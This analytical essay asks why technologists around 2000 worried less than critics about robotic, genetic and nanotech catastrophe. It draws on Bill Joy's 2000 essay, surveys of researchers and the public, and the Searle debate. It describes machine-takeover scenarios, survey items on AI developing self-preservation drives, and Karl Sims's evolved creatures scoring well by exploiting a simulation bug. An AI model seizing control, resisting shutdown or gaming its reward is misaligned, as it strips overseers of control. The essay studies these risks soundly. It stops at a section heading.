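# Why technologists around 2000 were less alarmed than critics by robotic and genetic catastrophe

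## The question Bill Joy asked in 2000

Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of single molecules) raised great hopes in the 1990s. Critics also warned publicly that one of them might kill everybody or leave machines instead of people in control of the future. Technologists, the people in universities and companies who did the research and built the products, seemed to worry less. Bill Joy (2000), a technologist himself, found this strange. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, he asked why people who knew about the dangers were so little troubled by them, and why he had taken so long to worry about them himself.

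Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of machines. In 2000 he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had cofounded. He had also written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create the programming language Java. By his own account, he had spent 25 years working on computers and networks without feeling that he was designing an intelligent machine.

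### How Joy came to worry

In the autumn of 1998, Joy was sitting in a hotel bar after a technology conference with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, had just shared a panel with Searle, and the two continued their argument. Kurzweil held that technical progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and had taken it for science fiction, but hearing it from Kurzweil shook him because he respected Kurzweil's record of imagining and building new things.

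Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which promised near-immortality to people who merged with their technology. Joy was most troubled by a passage about a future in which machines can do everything better than people. People then either let the machines make the decisions or keep control themselves. In the first case, without anyone seizing or surrendering power, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better. Eventually society is too complicated for human beings to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite has control and no longer has any use for everyone else. It may kill them, let them die out, or keep them comfortable and purposeless, like domestic animals.

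The reader learns only on turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote this. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy began handing friends the book and watching them discover who the author was, but he does not report what most of them said.

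He found a similar forecast in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme. Moravec compared robots to the northern placental mammals that entered South America when the isthmus of Panama rose. Their metabolisms and nervous systems were only slightly better than those of the southern marsupials, yet they wiped out almost all of them in a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to people, because their competition with one another for matter, energy and space would push prices beyond what people could pay. Taxes and laws might delay this, perhaps for a long while, but he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

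Joy had worried about nanotechnology once before and then stopped. In the mid-1980s he read *Engines of Creation*, by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, which described both a future of cheap abundance and the ways it could go wrong. In 1989 Joy told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not do their science without considering the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon, and he moved on to building software for the internet.

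In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy does not name a particular result, but the timing fits one reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Molecular Computer Takes a Major Stride*. Chemists at the University of California, Los Angeles and Hewlett-Packard had made simple logic gates out of molecules called rotaxanes. Their leader, James Heath, hoped to put the power of 100 workstations on a grain of sand in about a decade.

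This changed two of Joy's estimates. He had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Now he thought it could continue for another 30 years, making machines in 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (Doubling every eighteen months for 30 years gives about that factor.) He thought that would be enough for the machines Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. He also came to think that Drexler's "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, were likely within 20 years. When he went back to *Engines of Creation*, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

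### Why he feared these technologies more than the bomb

Joy grouped the technologies as GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. The resulting growth is easy to underestimate. If each microscopic machine took an hour to build a copy (an invented figure), one machine would become about a million after 20 hours and about a trillion after 40. Half of the machines at any moment would be less than an hour old, so anyone who noticed the problem late would have very little time to act. Joy knew a mild form of this from computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or a network.

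The extreme case in nanotechnology is grey goo, the runaway spread of self-copying microscopic machines that destroy living things. Drexler had imagined artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones, blow about like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, suggests "global ecophagy" as a more proper name. Drexler later played the scenario down. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he conceded that large-scale molecular manufacture does not need self-replicating machines, although runaway replicators remain possible in theory. Because he conceded this in 2004, it cannot explain why anyone was calm in 2000.

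Joy's narrower fear about genetics was that somebody would create a plague by accident, for military use or out of malice, as a grieving molecular biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. With robotics, he feared that machines would take control of the future by force, by competition or because people had come to depend on them.

Joy thought nuclear weapons had been easier to contain than GNR would be. Building one took rare materials and closely guarded information. Governments did the work in their own laboratories, inspectors could more or less tell civilian from military uses, and radioactivity was easy to measure. But companies were developing GNR for ordinary markets, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The worst danger, Joy thought, was that a small group or even one person would need only knowledge, not a large facility. He called this "knowledge-enabled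 mass destruction". The argument applies better to an engineered virus than to a robot, because Moravec's robot industries need factories and push people out without anyone intending it.

Joy cited other people's estimates and gave no probability of his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of optimism.

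Joy considered two ways out and rejected both. Emigrating into space would abandon most people on Earth, and the danger might follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it could attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, giving up certain lines of research because they are too dangerous. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by an international convention in 1972. He admitted that checking on commercial laboratories would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and would threaten privacy and trade secrets, and that scientists would need the courage to report their colleagues.

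So agreeing with Joy demanded a lot. A technologist might have believed that the danger was real but that relinquishment was hopeless, and therefore kept working without speaking up.

### His question and his scattered answers

The idea of a machine takeover was old by 2000. In 1951, Alan Turing warned of a "new danger" from machines that think better than people, a warning quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Science*, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, that learning machines might act too fast for anyone to stop them in time, and he complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected very intelligent machines to design all later ones. Technologists of Joy's generation therefore had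 ample opportunity to encounter the argument, so ignorance of it cannot fully explain why they were less alarmed than critics.

Joy put his question first to himself. Science fiction is full of robot disasters, so "why hadn't I been more concerned about such robotic dystopias earlier?" Then he turned to everyone else: "Why weren't other people more concerned about these nightmarish scenarios?" He offered one answer on the spot, and others turn up all through the essay:

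- Familiarity dulls people, who accept new things at once and have lived with so many breakthroughs that they miss one of a different kind (the computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy, by way of reassurance, that people would get used to merging with robots).
- The danger seemed distant, since the software Joy worked with was so fragile that thinking machines looked "very far in the future".
- Optimism played a part, because Drexler's utopia gave Joy "a sense of calm" and made the problems of the present feel less pressing.
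- Scientists absorbed in their work, in "the rapture of discovery and innovation", fail to see what their inventions will do.
- Companies stood to earn a great deal from GNR, and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers".
- Many people left the matter to others, telling Joy that universities were full of bioethicists and that experts had written about all this before.

Joy's explanations are intelligent guesses, based mostly on watching himself. He drew the ones about distance and optimism from his own past. The remark about bioethicists comes from acquaintances he does not name, and he inferred the one about profit from who was paying for the research. He ran no survey and did not compare technologists with any other group. That doesn't make him wrong. Wiener had already made a similar point about absorption, which he explained by time scales. He wrote that fifty years in the development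 of science are like a day in a person's life, so each scientist sees only a small part of the process and has to make a hard effort of imagination to judge whether it still serves the ends he cares about.

Joy's change of mind is better evidence than his theories about other people. When he became alarmed in 1998 and 1999, he had the same training, the same post at Sun and the same money at stake as before. His view of what was feasible had changed because of what people he trusted told him. Money and professional culture therefore cannot explain why he became alarmed, though they might explain why others did not. The section of *Engines of Creation* that he had forgotten also suggests that disbelief and inattention reinforce each other. Once the physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology was unlikely, he had little reason to keep its dangers in mind.

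### Different ways of staying calm

To be alarmed in the way Joy wanted, a person had to judge a catastrophe likely enough or grave enough that work should change or stop, and then say so. Joy came across people who did not take one or another of these steps. Searle thought the catastrophe could not happen. Drexler thought it could, and put his hopes in defences. Moravec expected robots to replace people and did not seem to mind. Joy himself had not attended to the matter before 1998. He assumed that those who knew the dangers and stayed silent were afraid, writing, "I don't know where these people hide their fear".

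Kaczynski, Moravec and Kurzweil all expected machines to surpass people. Kaczynski was horrified, Moravec was serene and Kurzweil was looking forward to it, so a forecast alone does not determine how alarmed a person will be.

The distinctions are easy to miss because the results look the same from outside. An example with invented numbers shows this. Four imaginary engineers in 2000 each estimate the chance that machines capable of a takeover will exist by 2100, the chance that safeguards would then fail, and how bad a takeover would be on a scale from 0 to 100. Multiplying the three estimates gives a rough expected harm, and in this example an engineer speaks up when it exceeds 5.

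| Engineer (invented) | Machines exist by 2100 | Safeguards then fail | Badness | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 50% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 50% | 1% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Cora | 50% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dan | 50% | 50% | 100 | 25, but he has never worked it out |

If a journalist asks the four engineers whether they are worried, all four will shrug. Ann does not believe the machines will be built, Bob trusts the safeguards, Cora sees the machines as worthy heirs, and Dan has a product to ship. A fifth engineer, Eve, might make the same estimates as Dan, have worked out what they imply, and be frightened, but still shrug because she needs her grant renewed.

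Suppose people learn that such machines are much closer than anyone thought. Ann raises her estimate from 1% to 50%, her expected harm jumps to 25, and she speaks up. This is roughly what happened to Joy over nanotechnology in 1999. The same news would barely change Bob's or Cora's expected harm, since even certainty that the machines are coming would only raise it from 0.5 to 1 for each of them. Bob would need to see a safeguard fail before he became alarmed, and Cora would need an argument about what is worth preserving. Dan would need free time, and Eve would need a promise of anonymity or a different employer.

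### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Researchers cannot distinguish Ann from Bob by asking only how worried they are. They would need separate questions, matching the columns, about how likely the technology is and by when, what would happen if it arrived, and how much that would matter. They would also have to ask critics and the general public the same questions at about the same date to be sure that technologists were unusually calm.

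If disbelief is the main explanation, the calm technologists should give low odds or distant dates, and alarm should rise after news like Hasslacher's. Many people who give early dates but aren't worried would be evidence against it, and would suggest that they trust defences or welcome machine successors. If the explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something they meet repeatedly or in small steps, newcomers should be more startled than veterans, and a sudden advance should frighten people more than an equally large one spread over ten years.

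To learn whether technical communities make people calm or attract calm people, researchers would have to survey the same people before they enter the field and again some years later. If future roboticists are already calmer than their classmates at the start, the difference is a selection effect, meaning it comes from who joins. If the two groups start out the same and diverge later, the difference comes from the roboticists' training or colleagues.

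Pressure from employers and funders should create a gap between what people say in public and what they say anonymously, and the gap should shrink when they retire or become financially secure. But money can also influence what people believe. An engineer who would lose a great deal if the danger were real may sincerely conclude that it is not, and her answers to an anonymous questionnaire will look exactly like Ann's. Distinguishing them would require comparing people with the same technical knowledge and different financial stakes, or the same person before and after the stakes changed.

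The calm technologists may have judged the evidence correctly, in which case we don't need psychology or money to explain their calm. In 2000 Joy expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become "enormously lucrative within this decade". Later, MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* described researchers who could switch molecules on and off in an eight-by-eight grid of wires, in a field where much was still a mystery. The physicists who had told Joy that nanotechnology would not work anytime soon seem to have judged its pace better than he did after he changed his mind.

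## How little concern there was, and how it has been measured

Joy assumed that other technologists were not worried. Technologists were less alarmed than critics partly by definition, because people become critics by arguing in public that a technology is dangerous, and any group looks calm compared with people selected for their alarm. A fairer comparison is with the general public. If most people in 2000 were no more frightened than technologists, then the technologists' calm needs no special explanation, and Joy should have asked why hardly anyone was alarmed.

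The evidence is patchy. In 1972, computer scientists answered a question about machine takeover, and in 2009 a panel of AI researchers discussed the subject. The evidence from 2000 itself comes from a symposium and letters to a magazine, and the people who spoke up were not a random sample. The best comparison of scientists with the public dates from 2007 and concerns nanotechnology.

### A poll from 1972

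The Edinburgh computer scientist Donald Michie (1973) reported the poll in *Nature*, in a paper titled *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Most of them thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. When asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

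Nearly half of the people who answered saw a substantial risk or worse, which is much more concern than Joy's essay would suggest. But Michie doesn't say how the 67 were chosen or how many of them answered this question, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer it. The answers were also given in words rather than probabilities, so one person might have meant 5 percent by "substantial" and another 50 percent.

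The word "ultimately" also puts no date on the takeover. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a later summary of the poll by a group that studies forecasts about AI, notes that almost nobody expected machines of human ability within twenty years. Opinion was roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer. A respondent could therefore think the risk substantial and still see it as a problem for a later generation. The poll measures concern but not alarm, because Michie reports no question about whether the work should change or stop.

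In June 1972 ten men from machine-intelligence research and connected industries met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from intelligent machines. According to Michie, who attended, one danger they considered was that computer networks might one day run a city's telephones, police, banks and hospitals, and its inhabitants might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This is close to the gradual surrender of decisions to machines in the Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy in 1998. The group discussed fairly modest remedies, such as audits of computer programs and research on software that helps people understand other software.

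They put off doing anything until the machines were more capable. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, treats their claim that 1972 was too early to speculate as disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. Whatever their motives, prominent researchers had discussed the loss of human control a generation before Joy and then continued their work. The poll and the meeting don't show how their successors felt 28 years later.

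### Joy's readers

*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July 2000 issue to replies from 85 readers to Joy's essay. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to an internet mailing list, describes them. People on the list had already harshly criticised the essay, and the message's writer expected readers of a magazine so optimistic about technology to do the same. Most of the replies were generally favourable. At a minimum, the readers applauded Joy and *Wired* for raising the issue, and many shared his forebodings. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it is easier to believe because the writer was disappointed by the replies.

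Some of the praise came from well-known technology enthusiasts. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of a computer expert who would step up in public with a moral crisis. Tim O'Reilly, president of the publisher O'Reilly & Associates, wished that Joy's words would move political leaders. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy agreed on the need to be actively concerned about technology's "dark side" and differed, if at all, over how much research to give up. He thought that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise, but that giving up narrower pieces of research might buy time to build defences. Vernor Vinge, another novelist, liked the distinction but was wary of bans whose enforcers would have to keep what everyone else gave up.

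Other readers doubted that intelligent machines were coming. In a letter reprinted on his website under *Letters to the Editor*, Jim Davies objected to Joy's argument from the growth of computing power. He wrote that much of the most advanced AI research did not even tax existing computers, and that the bottleneck was that nobody understood intelligence well enough.

We can't estimate what share of technologists worried from the letters printed in *Wired*, because readers chose whether to write, the editors chose what to print, and readers indifferent to the essay had no reason to send a letter. Praise is also weak evidence of alarm, since calling an essay important takes little effort, and most of those quoted on the mailing list stopped well short of asking anyone to close a laboratory. Still, other people who liked technology evidently shared Joy's concern, which surprised his critics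 on the mailing list.

### A stacked panel at Stanford

On 1 April 2000, as Joy's essay was coming out, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" He had read the recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec, which forecast that computers would surpass people within a century. In announcing the webcast, the Foresight Institute relayed his question of whether this forecast was "reasonable fact or complete fiction."

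He invited Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy, together with five others:

- John Holland and John Koza, computer scientists who bred programs by a kind of artificial evolution
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist connected with the Foresight Institute
- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*
- Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations

According to an attendee's report, the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel with speakers who already took seriously the idea that a manufactured system might have something like a mind. He did not want to spend the day on whether a machine could be conscious. Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil about that question in front of Joy, was not a speaker.

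This choice makes the symposium useless as a poll, but it helps test whether technologists were calm only because they thought machines could never think. Hofstadter had excluded people who were calm for that reason. If it were the only reason, the remaining speakers should have sided with Joy, but they did not. In notes that Craig Kaplan compiled, reproduced in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Joy is the only speaker who called for an end to the development of dangerous technologies.

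The others did not deny that there were dangers. Hofstadter described a "High IQ" route to destroying the planet, in which intelligent machines take over, and a "Low IQ" route, in which nanotechnology reduces everything to grey goo. Merkle divided the dangers of nanotechnology into accidents and deliberate misuse. But he opposed relinquishment, arguing that people who do no research do not know what they are talking about, that the "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, and that the technology could save lives. Moravec also thought relinquishment was unworkable.

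Holland was harder to classify as worried or not worried. He doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware, so he expected thinking machines much later than Kurzweil did. Yet he compared the dangers with those of the Manhattan Project, and he wanted organisations to regulate the work and encourage discussion to prevent irreversible mistakes.

If the attendee's report is right, the audience of 700 or 800 was not on Joy's side for most of the afternoon. Kurzweil got a big laugh when he read out a fake press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware because it might do harm. Kurzweil later conceded that going full speed ahead with everything was probably naive. After the formal proceedings, people crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour.

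The letters and the symposium both suggest a community that had given some thought to catastrophe, and much of the disagreement in them was about Joy's remedy. Very few technologists in 2000 would count as alarmed if that meant being willing to stop research, but a good many more would if it meant admitting there was a serious danger.

### The comfort of AI researchers in 2009

The clearest statement of calm came from the AI profession, nine years after Joy's essay. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members talked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California,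 where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of their work in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), described the panel's members as leading AI researchers who were enthusiastic about what AI would do for the world. The panel was sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", the process Good had imagined in 1965, in which machines design ever better machines. One of its three subgroups wanted to tell outsiders that such outcomes were unlikely and to share the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

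The members did worry that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to build cleverer computer viruses, or to learn a great deal about individuals and then harm them. They discussed who should pay when a machine makes a costly mistake, and they wanted research on checking how complex systems will behave. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. Most of the dangers they raised involved people misusing machines or machines malfunctioning, and these concerns would not have satisfied Joy.

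It is hard to know how many members shared the comfort, because the interim report gives no vote and no probabilities. If three of the 25 had been badly frightened, the chairs could still have written truthfully that the panel was sceptical overall. Horvitz chose the members, and AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, so it started from the assumption that some of them were myths.

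Selman later confirmed the general mood, though. In his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a feeling that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings about risk had come from outside the field, and the panel had found them too alarmist. He added that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear reasonably well.

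The AI researchers who were comfortable in 2009 would probably have been comfortable in 2000 too, when machines were weaker. Their comfort might have grown in the meantime, since Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, and disappointment can make a worried person relax. But there is no sign that the field's leaders were alarmed in 2000 and then calmed down.

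### Was the public any more worried?

In 2001 William Bainbridge put Joy's thesis to members of the public in an internet survey, which drew 3,909 volunteers, according to Flagg (2005) in *Nanotechnology and the Public*. Only 9 percent agreed that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology "are threatening to make humans an endangered species", almost word for word the line that *Wired* had printed under Joy's title. More than 57 percent agreed with a separate statement that human beings would benefit greatly from nanotechnology.

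People who volunteered for an internet survey about technology in 2001 were probably more enthusiastic about it than the general public, so 9 percent may be too low. Later surveys with representative samples do not suggest that it was far off, at least for nanotechnology. Flagg reviewed 20 documents and found that fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology and no more than a fifth could give any definition of it, so most are unlikely to have worried about grey goo. On the whole, they were positive about nanotechnology and expressed little fear or worry.

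This weakens Joy's puzzle by removing much of the contrast between calm technologists and a frightened public, and leaving a contrast with a fairly small number of critics. But it applies much more to nanotechnology than to robots, which everyone had heard of.

### When scientists worried more

A better comparison came in 2007, when a team in Wisconsin and Arizona surveyed nanotechnology scientists and the public at about the same time with identically worded questions. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) started with more than 90,000 publications on nanotechnology and narrowed their authors down to roughly 1,000 scientists in the United States whose work in the field had at least five citations. They wrote to these scientists and received 363 completed questionnaires. Interviewers also telephoned 1,015 American adults. The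 response rates were about 40 percent for the scientists and 31 percent for the public.

In most earlier controversies, such as those over nuclear power and genetically modified food, scientists had seen less risk than the public did. In the new survey, the public was again more concerned about five of the seven risks: loss of privacy, terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. But the scientists were more concerned about the other two, pollution and new health problems. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that 20 percent of the scientists and 15 percent of the public worried about pollution, while more than 30 percent of the scientists and 20 percent of the public worried about health.

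With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five percentage points on the pollution question, so the difference there is only just convincing. The gap on health is about twice as large and much harder to explain by chance.

Scheufele and colleagues explained the reversal by saying that scientists had heard more than the public about the possible dangers. Scientists and officials had been arguing for some time about whether nanoparticles were toxic, and in 2006 two British academies had recommended more research on the question, but newspapers and television had paid little attention. If this explanation is right, people who work on a technology can still worry about some of its dangers.

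The public was more worried than the researchers, however, about self-replicating machines, the risk closest to Joy's fears. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's nanotechnology programme, about one in ten members of the public thought "nanobots" were a risk, but only about one in twenty of the researchers did. This was the risk that worried people least.

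Even this small gap may have nothing to do with expertise. Highly cited scientists differ from the average adult in education and income, and probably in age and sex, any of which might affect how dangerous a person finds a new technology. A raw comparison of percentages can't separate these effects from the effect of expertise. To isolate expertise, researchers would have to compare nanotechnologists with otherwise similar people in other fields, such as historians at the same universities.

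The two groups may also have been answering different questions. A chemist who reads "self-replicating robots" might think of particular obstacles to building one, while somebody who has just learned the word "nanotechnology" from an interviewer has only a mental picture to judge by. Flagg reported that researchers had not yet found any influence on the public from novels and films about the subject, an obvious possible source of that picture.

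### Why a calm average can mislead

Surveys of AI researchers have become much more common since then, and they show that a single figure for "the experts" can mislead. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of those surveyed saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

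The median is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. If 40 percent of the answers are above 10 percent, the median must be 10 percent or lower, and it may be much lower. If 60 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 40 put it at 20 percent, the median is 1 percent, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the typical expert sees almost no danger. Yet the average is 8.6 percent, and two in five researchers see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. A similarly worried minority could have gone unnoticed among the 67 computer scientists in 1972 or on the AAAI panel.

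Field also ran a smaller survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI. Field invited 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those invited had written NeurIPS papers, and the rest included doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Field randomly assigned respondents reading from a set of four texts that included Joy's essay. The table shows some of their views before the reading, as average scores by occupation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

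| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

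At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with the statements in both the second and last rows, since the two percentages, 77 and 43, add up to 120 (assuming that nearly everybody answered both). These respondents presumably thought that researchers ought to take the danger seriously and that other people exaggerated it. Read alone, the last row suggests that AI researchers were very worried, while the second might suggest that they were tired of hearing about the danger. It is unclear whether Joy would have counted those who agreed with both statements as alarmed.

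Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that it could be switched off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. These links could be weak, because Field counted any correlation of at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another.

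The least worried respondents also knew the least about the arguments for worrying. Sixty-three percent of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in existence. People may become worried when they learn the arguments, as Joy did after reading Kurzweil, or worried people may go looking for arguments. A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first, and the few professional safety researchers in this one would produce some of the pattern by themselves.

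None of these figures can be applied to 2000. The researchers then were mostly different people, hardly any of them worked on AI safety for a living, and the machines were different too. Field warns that survey results only a few years old may no longer hold, because ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, changed what researchers expected. If one product could do that, 25 years of new products certainly could. Researchers in 2000 might have given a higher or lower chance of catastrophe than later researchers did, and surveying more of the later ones will not settle which.

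### How much of the puzzle survives

The evidence leaves a narrower question than the one Joy asked. At least some technologists were aware of the dangers, and there is little evidence that technologists were much calmer than ordinary people. In the 2007 surveys, the share of scientists worried about self-replicating machines was only about five percentage points lower than the share of the public.

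The public's lack of concern is easier to explain, because most people had never heard the argument. Leading AI researchers were familiar with it. The AAAI panel read earlier writing about the intelligence explosion, discussed it for months, and was still comfortable enough to want to reassure everyone else. That comfort needs an explanation even if the public was equally unconcerned. So does the position of people like Merkle and Kurzweil, who accepted that something terrible might happen but wanted most of the work to continue.

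Merkle and Kurzweil were addressing a different problem from the AAAI panel. They expected people to build the machines they were arguing about, whereas the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen at all.

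## The belief that dangerous machines were far off or impossible

The simplest explanation for doubts like the AAAI panel's is that AI researchers knew how poor their machines were. Roboticists in 2000 probably spent part of each week freeing robots that had got stuck in corridors, while newspaper readers could picture robots like those in films.

Technologists could have come to believe from experience alone, without greed or wishful thinking, that dangerous machines were far off or impossible. But this explanation covers several largely unrelated beliefs. Some people thought that machines could never have minds, some that software was too unreliable to take over anything, and some that thinking machines were possible but a long way off. In nanotechnology, the chemist Richard Smalley denied that Drexler's assemblers could work. None of these beliefs justifies calm without a further inference,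 which is often weaker than the belief itself.

### What robots could do in 2000

Hans Moravec described the state of the field at Hofstadter's Stanford symposium. He expected robots to succeed humanity, so he had no motive to understate their abilities. In the transcript published by organism.earth, he recalled the Stanford Cart, a robot that in 1979 took about five hours to travel thirty metres across a cluttered room while mapping about thirty objects.

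By 2000 a robot could carry a computer that performed a billion instructions a second. Moravec estimated that this roughly matched the power of the nervous system of a guppy, a small fish. He based the comparison on the computing power that efficient code would need to do the job of a few hundred neurons, such as finding edges in an image. He admitted that Kurzweil, who wanted to imitate the neurons themselves, would need more computing power for the same animal.

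Many research robots could find their way down hallways with two-dimensional maps, but they got lost or stuck about once a day. A warehouse running 100 of them around the clock would have to rescue one about every 14 minutes. Moravec hoped that robots with three-dimensional maps would go months between failures. Hardly anyone was buying these robots yet. A couple of hundred security robots patrolled warehouses. Robotic cleaning machines had failed in the 1980s because a specialist had to map every room, so it was cheaper to pay somebody the minimum wage to push the machine.

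In 2000, Moravec expected a vacuum cleaner that could map a house before 2010, a general-purpose robot with the abilities of a lizard perhaps as soon as 2010, and one comparable to a mouse about ten years later. He thought robots that could reason would take thirty or forty years. His colleagues had some reason to discount these dates. *The Universal Robot* (1991) ranked the best robots with the simpler invertebrates and said that ten more years of progress in computing should make reptile-like machines possible, but nine years later Moravec still put them about ten years away.

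### Machines without minds

John Searle's objection to Kurzweil in the hotel bar was that a computer could never have a mind, however fast it became. His best-known argument for this is the Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a book of rules written in English. Somebody passes a question in Chinese under the door. He follows the rules to write an answer that makes sense to a Chinese speaker and passes it back, without understanding the question or the answer. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, he argues, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

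Rodney Brooks, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, gave a common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). He pointed out that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle is one component of the room, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that the whole system lacks understanding. Brooks quoted Searle calling it "empirically absurd" to think that silicon could duplicate the powers of neurons, and complained that Searle never explained what was special about neurons. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, attributed the disagreement, which continues among philosophers, to a gulf between traditional philosophical intuitions and the newer sciences of mind.

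We can see what the argument implies for safety without settling it. Searle stipulates that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so he denies the machine only an inner life and none of the abilities that could make it dangerous. If somebody asks the room how to break into a bank's computers, the instructions will work equally well whether or not anything in the room understands them.

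People lose out to Moravec's robot industries, and to the machines in Kaczynski's passage, without the machines wanting anything. A defender of Searle might argue that a thing without a mind has no motives and so cannot want to take over, but that would not rule out either scenario.

Brooks's book contains a real, harmless example of mindless systems doing what nobody intended. In the 1990s Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in a simulated world, letting the better performers reproduce. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored them by how much they moved in a few seconds. Soon he had very tall creatures that scored well by falling over. Others moved by beating their own bodies with their limbs, which worked because of a bug in the simulated physics. Sims had to be very careful about what he rewarded. Rewarding the wrong thing in a system that controlled something important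 could do real damage, even if the system had no motives.

If Searle is right, some of the futures technologists looked forward to are worse than they seemed. People who followed Kurzweil's advice and copied themselves into computers would die, leaving behind machines that talked like them. Moravec's robots would inherit a world in which nobody experienced anything. Believing Searle was therefore a reason to be more alarmed by Kurzweil's and Moravec's books.

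### Software that breaks before it bends

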